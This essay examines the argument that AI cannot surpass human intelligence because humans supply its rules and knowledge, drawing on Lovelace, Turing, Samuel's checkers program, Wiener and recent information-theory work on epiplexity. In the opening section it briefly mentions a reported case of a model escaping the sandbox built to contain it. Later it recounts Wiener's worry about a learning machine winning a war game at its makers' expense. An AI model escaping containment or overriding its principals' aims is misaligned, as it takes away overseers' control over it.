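# Can AI Surpass Human Intelligence If Its Knowledge and Rules Come from Humans?

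## The argument and the terms it uses

The origin argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot surpass human intelligence because its rules and its knowledge come from humans. Its defenders apply it to self-learning systems too: a program may change with experience, but people wrote the procedure by which it changes and people chose the experience. They have included Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who in the 1950s taught a computer to play checkers well enough to beat him. In full the argument has four steps:

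1. People supply the program, the rule by which it learns, the goal it trains toward and the data it learns from.
2. Whatever the system later knows derives from these.
3. What derives from a source cannot exceed that source.
4. So AI can grow without limit in quantity, but not in quality.

Most people who use the argument give only part of it. *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?*, in the Otago Daily Times, holds that no AI system can develop a desire to escape its limits and do something its programmers did not intend, because it "is just a computer program". That covers the first two steps. Samuel wrote more bluntly in *Science* in 1960 that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). *The Argument*, the opening of Bell's serial history of computing, sums up the claim as the view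 that a machine is only ever "the instrument of its instructions". Bell also mentions a laboratory's paper about a model that escaped the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) its creators had built to contain it, which at least casts some doubt on the Otago article's claim.

### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The most quoted lines in this debate come from Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843). Charles Babbage, an English mathematician and inventor, had lectured in Turin in 1840 on a machine he called the Analytical Engine. Luigi Menabrea, then a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it and added seven notes, lettered A to G.

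The Analytical Engine was a design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. Nobody built it, but *An Enchantress of Number?* points out that it would have come about a hundred years before the modern computer age if someone had. Babbage took its control system from the Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns according to punched cards. Some of the engine's cards specified the arithmetic operations and their order. Others fetched numbers from the storage columns and sent the results back. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and a person had to calculate the first entries of a table before the machine could extend it. Users of the Analytical Engine would need to know only the sequence of operations. Lovelace thought such sequences could apply to more than numbers, and that the engine might compose music if someone expressed the relations between notes in a suitable form.

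After making these large claims, she used the last note, Note G, to guard against exaggeration. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her next sentence, which many people leave out when they quote her, says that the engine can carry an analysis through but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Its job, in her view, is to help people make available what they already know. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons for doubting that AI is dangerous, still lists the whole passage among the objections and answers it in a line, by pointing to counterexamples from modern systems.

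The word "anticipating" is important because Lovelace denies that the engine could reach a mathematical truth before the people who know the relevant laws. She had set a matching limit in Note A, where she wrote that the engine's powers "are co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis itself". A machine that only carries out orders can still produce results nobody has seen. Lovelace's own example in Note G does this by computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears throughout mathematics, and the same twenty-five operation cards suffice however far the engine continues it.

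Yet she thought people would learn something from using the engine. In Note A she compares preparing the cards to investing capital for a much larger return, and in Note G she expects that recasting mathematics for the engine would help people see old subjects in new ways. She credits that gain to people, and the engine itself did not learn. It could switch from one set of operations to another when a stated condition arose, but a person had put both sets on the cards.

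Her lines became an objection to computers only a century later. The physicist Douglas Hartree disliked the phrase "electronic brain" and wrote to the *Times* in 1946 that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book he supported this with Lovelace's words. He seems to have been the first computer pioneer of his century to acknowledge her work, according to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). Alan Turing named the point "Lady Lovelace's objection" and replied that machines often surprised him and that a machine could learn. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) classes the current complaint that language models "only replicate patterns" as an assumption of Lovelace's type.

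### A learner small enough to check by hand

In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, Denning and Lewis define machine learning as covering programs that develop their function from many examples instead of from rules that programmers set. These programs still involve rules, but in a different place, and a very small program can show where.

Suppose an author wants a program that predicts one number, *y*, from another, *x*, by means of a straight line, *y = ax + b*. She does not know the slope *a* or the intercept *b*. What she writes is a rule for finding them: measure how far a line misses each known point, square the misses, add them up, and take the line with the smallest total. This is the method of least squares. Writing x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the known values, the rule comes down to two formulas:

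$$a = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - a\bar{x}$$

Now she gives the program the points (1,3), (2,5) and (3,7). The averages of *x* and *y* are 2 and 5. The top of the fraction is (−1)(−2) + (0)(0) + (1)(2) = 4 and the bottom is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 2 and the intercept is 5 − 2·2 = 1. For *x* = 10, which is not in the data, the program predicts 21. The author did not write the slope or the intercept into the program. If she changes the last point to (3,10), the same code returns a slope of 3.5 and an intercept of −1.

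The same parts appear in much larger systems, including language models. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it.

| Term | In the line-fitting program | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Program | everything the author typed | the code that turns a text into a guess at the next word, and the code that trains it |
| Learning rule | the two formulas | a procedure that adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of text |
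| Parameters (or weights) | the slope and the intercept | billions of numbers |
| Objective | a small sum of squared misses | a small prediction error |
| Evaluator | the calculation that scores a line against the points | a comparison with the word that really came next |
| Training data | three points | text, most of it by people |

People write or collect everything in the table except the parameters, which the training process sets. Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own attempts instead of on examples to copy. The evaluator that gives the scores may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human judge.

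Least squares needs only the four operations of arithmetic, so Babbage's engine could have run the line-fitting program. Lovelace's remark would have been true of the program, which does what its author knows how to order it to perform. But the author orders it to find the best line without specifying which line that is, and she can supply the data without understanding them. If the three points were measurements of a spring under different loads, the spring's stiffness would have determined the slope, even though a person wrote the measurements down.

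### Why step 3 carries the weight

The first two of the argument's four steps are true of this program. Step 1 holds because the program's author supplied the rule, the objective and the points, and step 2 holds because the slope and the intercept follow from the rule and the points alone. Neither fact limits how good the line can be or prevents it from predicting better than the author would have guessed. Such a limit would have to come from step 3, the premise that what derives from a source cannot exceed it, which anyone arguing for the conclusion has to defend separately.

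The premise came naturally to programmers sixty years ago because they had to tell a computer in minute detail both what to do and how to do it, as Burck (1964) explained in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long report for *Fortune*. To make a computer write like Shakespeare, somebody would first have to decide exactly what makes Shakespeare so good and then turn the answer into rules, which might take more talent than Shakespeare had. Burck similarly quotes Samuel as saying that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than duplicating the intelligence in question.

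If a programmer has to understand an ability before a machine can have it, then the programmer's understanding limits what the machine can do. But the machine found the slope of 2 without the programmer knowing it first. Samuel could answer that knowing how to fit any line is a higher sort of understanding than having one line. For three points that is a fair answer, since the programmer can redo the whole calculation with a pencil. It is much less obvious that someone who understands the learning rule of a system with billions of parameters therefore understands what the system has learned.

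Some defenders treat the premise as fully general. In a 2024 Mind Matters article, the writer applies it to the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a computer program will ever stop running. No program can solve this problem for every case, but a program can solve it for some, and the writer treats the human mind as a powerful but partial detector of this kind. If a detector can only come from a stronger detector, then the mind must come from something stronger than itself. The chain cannot go back forever, so the writer ends it with an intelligence that is not computational.

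The reasoning is consistent, but it requires denying that natural selection produced the human mind with no intelligence to start from. Anyone who accepts that account of the mind already has a counterexample to step 3. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made a related point in Burck's report. They argued that genes program a person at birth, and that the person's talents then depend on how he absorbs experience. If being programmed limits how intelligent a machine can become, it should limit people in the same way.

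There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. If nothing can exceed its source, machines should be unable to outdo their makers in speed or memory, yet everyone agrees that they do. Defenders therefore have to restrict the premise to quality. They must say that a machine can gain knowledge, speed, memory or copies of itself while using the concepts and methods it was given, but cannot gain new ones. That distinction may be defensible, but they have to explain why a human origin blocks one kind of gain and permits the other.

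None of this addresses other arguments for a similar conclusion. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in a 2022 book that the University at Buffalo summarises, argue that nobody can model the human brain mathematically in a way that would let the model run on a computer. Their argument does not depend on whether machines draw on human data, so it needs a separate reply.

### What "surpass" can mean

By 1964 Samuel's checkers program consistently beat him, but he still denied that it was categorically superior to people. His denial was compatible with his losses because "surpass" has at least three senses.

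A machine can beat its designers at one task. Samuel's checkers program beat him after he gave it two routines, one for remembering past positions and their outcomes and one for improving how it evaluated positions. In this sense the question has been settled for sixty years, and a defender of the argument can concede the point without weakening it.

The claim that a machine may beat all humans at most tasks is far larger, but people can still check it by measuring results. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the optimists in Burck's report, predicted that within thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. He conceded that this would happen only after very smart people had worked very long hours, but he did not think that owing their abilities to human effort would limit what the machines could do.

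Surpassing humans could also mean thinking in a way they cannot, but Samuel denied that his program did this. It won through infallible memory, accuracy and speed, which let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. In Burck's paraphrase, it did not use "information or techniques unknown or unknowable to man". The popular version of this argument, in *Why machines may never be smarter than us*, is that a computer that outpaces people on an unsolved problem has not shown that it was smarter, "just that it was faster".

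However, "unknown" and "unknowable" are very different standards. People may study a technique that is unknown today and adopt it tomorrow. A machine can also develop a technique too quickly for its programmers to understand it in time, even if they could have followed it given several years. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the article that Samuel was answering in *Science*, warned of learning machines whose unforeseen strategies develop "at rates that baffle their programmers".

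Delacroix's *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* sets a different standard. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move whose value no expert had anticipated, and experts had to reconsider their understanding of the game. Delacroix calls the move generative but not original. She argues that it was only one of the many moves the rules permit, and that finding it did not require the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own. The first reason would also rule out every move by a human master, since the rules permit those too. The second is a real requirement, but it concerns what kind of agent made the move, and a machine could fail to meet it and still find ideas that no person had found.

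In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to make "originate" testable with their Lovelace Test. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) explains that a machine passes if it produces an output through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how. Critics objected that no machine can pass, because anyone with the means to build it can explain the output given enough time and, for a learning system, can deduce the data needed to produce it. If the critics are right, failing the test is not evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. A more useful standard would be whether the machine arrives at concepts or methods that solve problems more of the old ones could not, regardless of whether its designer can explain how.

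## What the program fixes and what learning adds

A learning machine starts with a program, a goal and data that people gave it, and according to steps 1 and 2 of the origin argument, everything it later knows traces back to them. Turing accepted most of this when he answered Lovelace. Hartree had quoted her and allowed that somebody might yet build a machine that learns, and Turing (1950) was "in thorough agreement" with him. On his reading, Lovelace had no evidence that the engine could think for itself, but that was not evidence that it couldn't. He adds that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, which he thought had probably escaped both her and Babbage. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other machine that works in separate steps, so if any such machine can learn, the engine could have learned too.

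### Surprise and the child machine

Turing first replied to a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that machines surprised him constantly, mostly because he worked out in a hurry what they would do and got it wrong. That proves little, since an adding machine will surprise anyone who adds badly. Turing had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. But nobody would call such a program original. Delacroix, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), finds it "peculiar" that Turing replaced originating with surprising.

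His explanation of why people deny the surprises is better. He thought they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences, so working them out adds nothing. But people who know the axioms of a mathematical theory still have to work out its theorems, and someone can know every rule of checkers and still play badly.

The second reply is that a machine can learn. In the abstract of *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, Abramson (2008) argues that Turing's interest in learning machines belongs with his response to Lovelace rather than with his answer to the objection from mathematical logic. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years, provided they never threw anything away. He therefore proposed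 writing a program for a child's mind instead, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it.

Part of the machine's education would consist of rewards and punishments. A reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what led to it, and a punishment makes it less likely. Turing saw that this is a slow way to teach. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the machine cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so it would also need instructions in some language. Turing had taught a child machine a few things himself, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

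He also noticed that the whole idea looks like a contradiction. The rules of a machine should describe how it will react whatever its history, so how can they change? His answer was that they do not. What changes is a humbler set of rules "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In modern notation, let *x* be what the machine receives, *y* its response, *r* the reward or punishment, and θ its parameters. Then at each step *t*:

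$$y_t = f(x_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, x_t, y_t, r_t)$$

The programmer writes *f*, which turns an input into a response, and *U*, the learning rule. Both stay the same while the machine runs, but θ can change at every step, so the machine may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday. The objector is right that *f* and *U* determine how the machine will respond to any given history. But because the response also depends on the history, nobody can work it out from *f* and *U* alone.

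Turing compared this with the Constitution of the United States, whose framers laid down how Congress makes laws without writing the laws that Congress has made since. The parallel is loose, because the Constitution also provides for its own amendment. A practical consequence, Turing wrote, is that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Lovelace's remark about ordering the engine to perform fits ordinary computing, but Turing thought it sounded strange when applied to teaching.

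Turing also recommended giving the machine a random element. Suppose it has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It could start at 51 and go up one at a time, reaching the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. Or it could pick numbers at random until one works. Turing regarded learning as a similar search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He expected there to be many satisfactory solutions, so he thought random picking was the better method. A human still sets the test that the number must pass, even though no human chooses which numbers are drawn. In a talk the following year, Turing returned to the claim that nobody can make a machine do their thinking for them. He again held that an intelligent machine would have to learn from experience, probably with an educator choosing some of the experiences.

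### What Samuel wrote and what his program worked out

Turing's proposal had produced few results, but Samuel soon had a working program and kept a careful record of what he had put into it. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time, the program could learn to play a better game than he could.

To choose a move, the program looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, normally for at least three moves and never for more than twenty. It scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick whatever was worst for the machine. The score of a position was a sum:

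$$S = P + w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2 + \dots + w_{16} t_{16}$$

*P* measures the advantage in pieces. Each *t*, which Samuel called a term, measures another feature of the position, such as how freely the two sides can move. Each *w* is that feature's weight.

| Samuel wrote | The program set |
|---|---|
| the rules of checkers and the look-ahead search | nothing |
| the rule that an advantage in pieces is good | nothing |
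| a list of 38 further terms that might matter | which 16 of them counted at any one time |
| the procedure for adjusting weights | the size of each weight, and whether the feature counted for or against a position |

The program corrected its weights using its own search, without a human telling it which weights were right. After a move, it compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the terms that had favoured the position deserved more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each term agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record. After each move, the term with the worst record got a mark against it. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of a reserve list, and the term at the top of the list replaced it.

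Samuel tested this by having the program play as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring after every move. Beta kept the same scoring throughout a game and adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha won. Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally, and played extremely poorly for seven games. Between the fifteenth and twenty-first games, some fairly good amateurs played it and found it tricky but beatable. By the twenty-eighth, it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. At least 20 different terms had held the largest weight at some point, and two of them had returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now lowered a position's score for features that had once raised it. Samuel took these swings as a sign that the learning was still erratic, and he changed the procedure to steady it.

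Samuel's program played better than average but was far from a champion. *Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory book, rates Samuel himself as a below-average checkers player and adds that he consulted experts. A later version of the program won a game against the master Robert Nealey in 1962, but Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* still described it as unable to outplay masters. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement for its day that never lived up to the claims made for it.

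A defender of the origin argument can reply that Samuel was only one of the program's human sources, since some of its 38 terms had a vague relation to what experts look for, and that the program did not surpass the experts. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the program as proof that machines can outdo all of humanity. It supports step 3 less well, because that step is supposed to explain *why* a machine cannot exceed its source, and the experts never gave the program their weights. In the draft of a third paper, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel writes that the program had only the rules and some limited expert knowledge "as filtered through this programmer". He had also resisted the temptation to give it standard openings. So a below-average player gave the program an incomplete list of things to look at, and the program learned for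 itself how much each of them was worth.

Samuel was not very impressed by this. The same draft attributes the improvement more to "brute speed" than to any merit in the procedure, and he came to think that he should have got masters to explain their reasons. The program could also select and drop terms, but it could not invent them. Samuel knew that people would object to this and answered that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way for a program to generate terms. He could not always supply them either, since he tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use. Several of the terms he did include had nothing to do with the usual lore of the game, and he had found them more or less by accident.

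The program therefore played better than Samuel while using only the vocabulary he had given it. A defender of the origin argument can call this a quantitative gain and keep the claim about quality, but can no longer say that Samuel already knew how to play that well.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener used checkers programs as his main evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He granted that the list of factors these machines can consider may be rigid, but he saw originality in their tactics and "even in the detailed weighting of their strategy", which is almost exactly what the right-hand column of the table above shows. He ranked machines that play by a fixed policy lowest, followed by machines that improve their policy by learning. He saw no foreseeable limit to how far engineers could extend this series, though he expected the brain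 to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

Samuel's program had just learned to beat him, yet he answered that a machine puts out only what someone has put into it. The rest of his reply, as excerpted by Today in Science History, helps explain why. He denied that a machine has a will, and wrote that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

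The two men need not have disagreed about how the program worked. Wiener was writing about how well a machine performs and what it finds out, and Samuel about whose purposes it serves. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Yet in the same comments he expected computers to enter many of the domains that Wiener had once thought closed to them, so he was not arguing that their abilities were narrowly limited. Wiener agreed that people supply the purpose, which was what worried him. If the rules for winning a war game differ from what a country wants, a machine that learns from the game may try to win by those rules even if doing so sacrifices the country.

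### Three meanings of "derives from humans"

The two men could misunderstand each other because "derives from humans" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about causal origin, that without people the machine and its knowledge would not exist. It can be a claim about authorship, that some person worked out the content before the machine had it. Or it can be a claim about goals, that people chose what the machine works towards.

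Learning leaves causal origin intact. Without Samuel there would have been no program and no weights, and a random element would not change that.

Samuel also still chose the program's goal. He points out that if he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have become better and better at it. Fixing the piece-advantage term also prevented a useless solution. The program learned by making its first score of a position agree with its later one, and without the fixed term it could have done this perfectly by using only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board.

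Authorship is what learning changes. Samuel wrote the 38 terms, but neither he nor anyone else wrote the weights.

If "derives" refers to causal origin, step 2 is true but step 3 is false, since children owe their existence to their parents and often outdo them. Step 3 is also false if "derives" refers to who chose the goal, because choosing a goal doesn't limit how well somebody else can reach it. Step 3 has some plausibility only if "derives" refers to authorship, because a machine that merely repeats what people have already worked out will not know more than they do. But in that sense step 2 is false for a machine that learns, so the argument looks sound only if "derives" changes its meaning between the two steps.

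Samuel's design fixed every combination of terms and weights the program could ever reach, but he didn't know which of them played good checkers. There are more than 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms out of 38, even before assigning weights. A defender might say that Samuel still authored the weights in a sense, because he specified all the possibilities, but whoever settled the alphabet specified every English book in the same sense.

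### The parity reply

The parity reply extends Newell and Simon's point about genes to the language people learn from others and the knowledge they get from teachers and books. If people can be original despite these influences, the human origin of a machine's knowledge and rules cannot alone rule out originality in the machine. Turing made this point by asking who can be sure that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

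Recent psychology gives the reply some support. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, tie human achievement to "communities of knowledge", in which each person depends on many contributions from others and is unaware of most of them. Written language made such communities global. Pothos and Widdows still distinguish chatbots from people because they think chatbots lack a body and, apparently, awareness, but neither gap depends on who supplied the knowledge.

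Samuel anticipated this reply. He wrote that anyone who rejects his view must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as a machine's. His objection therefore depends on people not being mechanical. Turing had already argued that the lack of a rulebook for human conduct could not prove that people aren't mechanical. People may not follow any complete set of rules they could state, but they may still obey laws of nature that determine what they do, and no amount of searching would show that such laws don't exist.

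Lovelace's more recent defenders look for a difference elsewhere. In *Against Machine Originality*, a student prize-contest essay, Fung (2025) sets out the parity reply fairly, then answers that children can revise their goals and shift their interests in ways nobody set in advance, whereas people decide what counts as a better answer from ChatGPT. In her piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Delacroix similarly separates "operational" autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division shares with a computer that plays Go, from creative autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules one was given. People can question and change even the values they grew up with. Because today's learning machines arguably cannot, she holds that Lovelace's insight "still rings true".

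This difference is real, but it concerns goals rather than ability. A girl whose parents choose the violin for her may still play it better than they ever could. To argue that the difference limits ability, a defender would have to add that the best ideas come from people who change the question, so a machine with a fixed goal will never have them. That may be true of some discoveries, but it is unclear how many, because a machine with a fixed goal can still have new intermediate goals. Samuel described the lesser terms in his scoring sum as intermediate goals on the way to winning, and his program chose among them. To find out whether a machine with a broad fixed goal, such as proving theorems, can arrive at questions nobody had asked, we have to look at what machines produce.

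Other writers defend only the claim that AI has human roots. Ghimire and Ashkan (2025), in *From artificial to organic*, an opinion article on digital health, describe AI systems as "deeply and inescapably rooted in human inputs" and a language model's clever phrases as echoes of human writing. They mainly conclude that if a biased dataset produces a biased model, the people who assembled the data should answer for it. That conclusion follows from causal origin and from the choice of goals. They do not infer a limit on AI's abilities, and they expect these systems to find patterns that people have missed. They also discuss superintelligence as something medicine should prepare for.

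## Whether information theory or logic sets the limit

Several mathematical theorems closely resemble step 3 of the origin argument, the premise that what derives from a source cannot exceed it. They hold regardless of who worked out what, so the fact that nobody wrote the weights in Samuel's checkers program is no objection to them. If one of them limited what a machine can do with material from people, it would prove the origin argument.

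### The data processing inequality

Claude Shannon's theory of information measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose someone picks a number *X* from 1 to 8 at random. Learning the number removes 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no questions would have found it. But we only hear a report *Y* of whether the number is above 4, which is worth 1 bit. Whatever we then write down on the strength of that report, call it *Z*, cannot reveal more than 1 bit about the number, however clever we are. In general, if *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*, then

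$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where *I*(*X*;*Y*), the mutual information, is the number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X*. This is the data processing inequality. It still holds if we toss coins while producing *Z*.

Let *X* be the world, *Y* everything people have written about it, and *Z* a model trained on that writing. The model cannot contain more information about the world than the writing does. If no surviving text has any trace of what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, no amount of training will recover it.

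But that isn't enough to defend step 3. The inequality compares the model with all of the writing, and no person has read more than a tiny part of it, let alone worked out what it implies. The inequality also stops applying once the machine can get information about the world in another way, such as through a camera or a laboratory instrument.

Information theory also has no bearing on questions that logic alone settles. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so in Shannon's terms anyone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about the answer. Yet nobody knows what the answer is. Turing complained that people wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Shannon's measure depends on that assumption, which is harmless in the study of telephone lines but causes problems in a theory of learning.

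### The Kolmogorov bound

Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities and measures a single object. The complexity *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. A million zeros need one line of code, and the first million digits of π need perhaps a page. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by a constant at most. For any program *f* that turns *x* into *f*(*x*),

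$$K(f(x)) \le K(f) + K(x) + c$$

To prove this, we join the shortest program for *x* to the shortest program for *f* and add a few fixed instructions, of length *c*, that feed the first program's output into the second. The combined program prints *f*(*x*), so the shortest program for *f*(*x*) cannot be longer than the combined one.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess without learning from human games. Let *x* be the rules of chess, which take up a few hundred bytes according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Let *f* be the training procedure, a short program with a short seed for its random numbers. The output *f*(*x*) is a network with tens of millions of parameters, but by the bound it contains hardly more information than the rules and the training code. By this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, a conclusion that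 Finzi and colleagues describe as "clearly missing the mark".

A defender of the origin argument might accept the conclusion and say that AlphaZero merely unpacked what was already in the rules. By that reasoning, number theorists have never exceeded their source either, because a short program can print the theorems of arithmetic one after another, starting from the axioms. By this measure, a list of the first billion theorems contains little more than the axioms do.

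The bound also concerns complexity, which is a poor guide to ability. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. No human could beat it, and it would be about as complex as the rules of chess, though it would take an absurdly long time to move. A file of random numbers as large as AlphaZero's network cannot play chess at all, yet it is far more complex than either AlphaZero or the perfect program.

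Neither the inequality nor the bound accounts for computing time. Kolmogorov's measure counts the length of a program but not how long it runs. With unlimited computation, the rules of chess would be enough to produce perfect play.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They call the quantity epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

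Suppose we want to send some data *X* to a colleague in as few bits as possible. We may first send a program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then send the data in a code based on those probabilities. Likely data get short codes, so the second part takes log 1/*P*(*X*) bits. The program has to do its work within *T* steps. Among all programs that fast, let *P*\* be the one with the smallest expected total:

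$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

Epiplexity *S*, the length of the best program, measures the structure in the data. Time-bounded entropy *H* measures what remains unpredictable.

For example, suppose a source prints 1,000 independent bits, each with a 90% chance of being 1. The raw output takes 1,000 bits. If a program that encodes the 90% probability takes 20 bits, the coded data take about 469 more on average, for a total of 489. If no fast program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 20 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and the highest possible entropy, while an endlessly alternating 0101 has very little of either.

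The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a secret key into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. If a generator stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the key determines everything. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer without the key, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The deterministic program has created information for that observer, but only the useless, random kind, and the output's epiplexity stays close to a constant.

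Nobody can search through all programs to find *P*\*, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. For each new item, they record the loss, which is the number of bits the network needs to encode the item just before learning from it. They then subtract the number of bits the finished network would need for the same item, and add up the differences. If the network needs 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits for four successive items and the finished network needs 2 for each, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. It is large only if the network keeps learning from the data for a long time.

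This method is not rigorous, as its inventors admit, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and does not guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. They also use a stricter method, which trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives figures several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. With the stricter method, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail.

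### Computation that creates structure

The paper centers on three apparent paradoxes, statements that classical information theory supports and practice seems to contradict. One is that deterministic computation cannot create information. The pseudorandom generator is already a problem for this claim, but random-looking noise is no use to a learner. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to find out whether computation can also create structure.

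Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depended only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight combinations of three values, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 256 such tables. The researchers trained language models to read a starting row and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
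|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | fell quickly, then stopped | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | did not fall | very high | almost none |
| 54 | its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | kept falling slowly | medium | high |

At each step, Rule 15 shifts the row one place to the right and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so each cell has the value that started 48 places to its left, and a model that has found this has nothing more to learn. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a model can keep improving as it learns more of them.

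The three rules are equally short and ran for the same length of time. By Kolmogorov's measure, none of them adds more than a few bits to the starting row. Yet only Rule 54 gave the models a lot to learn, and nobody would find its travelling patterns by reading its eight-entry table.

In a further experiment with Rule 54, some models worked out intermediate rows on the way to the final one. With little computing power, they did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain threshold, they suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. An observer that lacks the computing power for the full calculation uses a richer knowledge of patterns instead. The researchers infer this from the loss and did not identify the patterns inside the networks, but the account is plausible and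 also fits people. Chess players, for example, talk about weak squares and open files because they cannot calculate every line to the end.

Another of the three statements is that the order of data makes no difference to their information content. In Shannon's theory, learning *x* and then *y* gives exactly as much information as learning *y* and then *x*. But order can matter when computation is limited. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, yet may never recover them from the product. To test the effect of order on learning, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. Some models saw the moves followed by the final position, which they could predict by tracking the moves. Others saw the final position first and had to reconstruct the moves. The position-first data were harder to predict, but the models trained on them extracted more structure. After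 further training on 50,000 examples, these models matched the moves-first models on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

The remaining statement, which bears directly on the origin argument, is that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues note that one could reasonably infer from this that AI trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence. They reply with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader who can predict the murderer's name before it is revealed near the end of a murder mystery has worked it out from the evidence. The author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, without having to work anything out from them. Predicting a text can therefore require an ability that writing it did not require.

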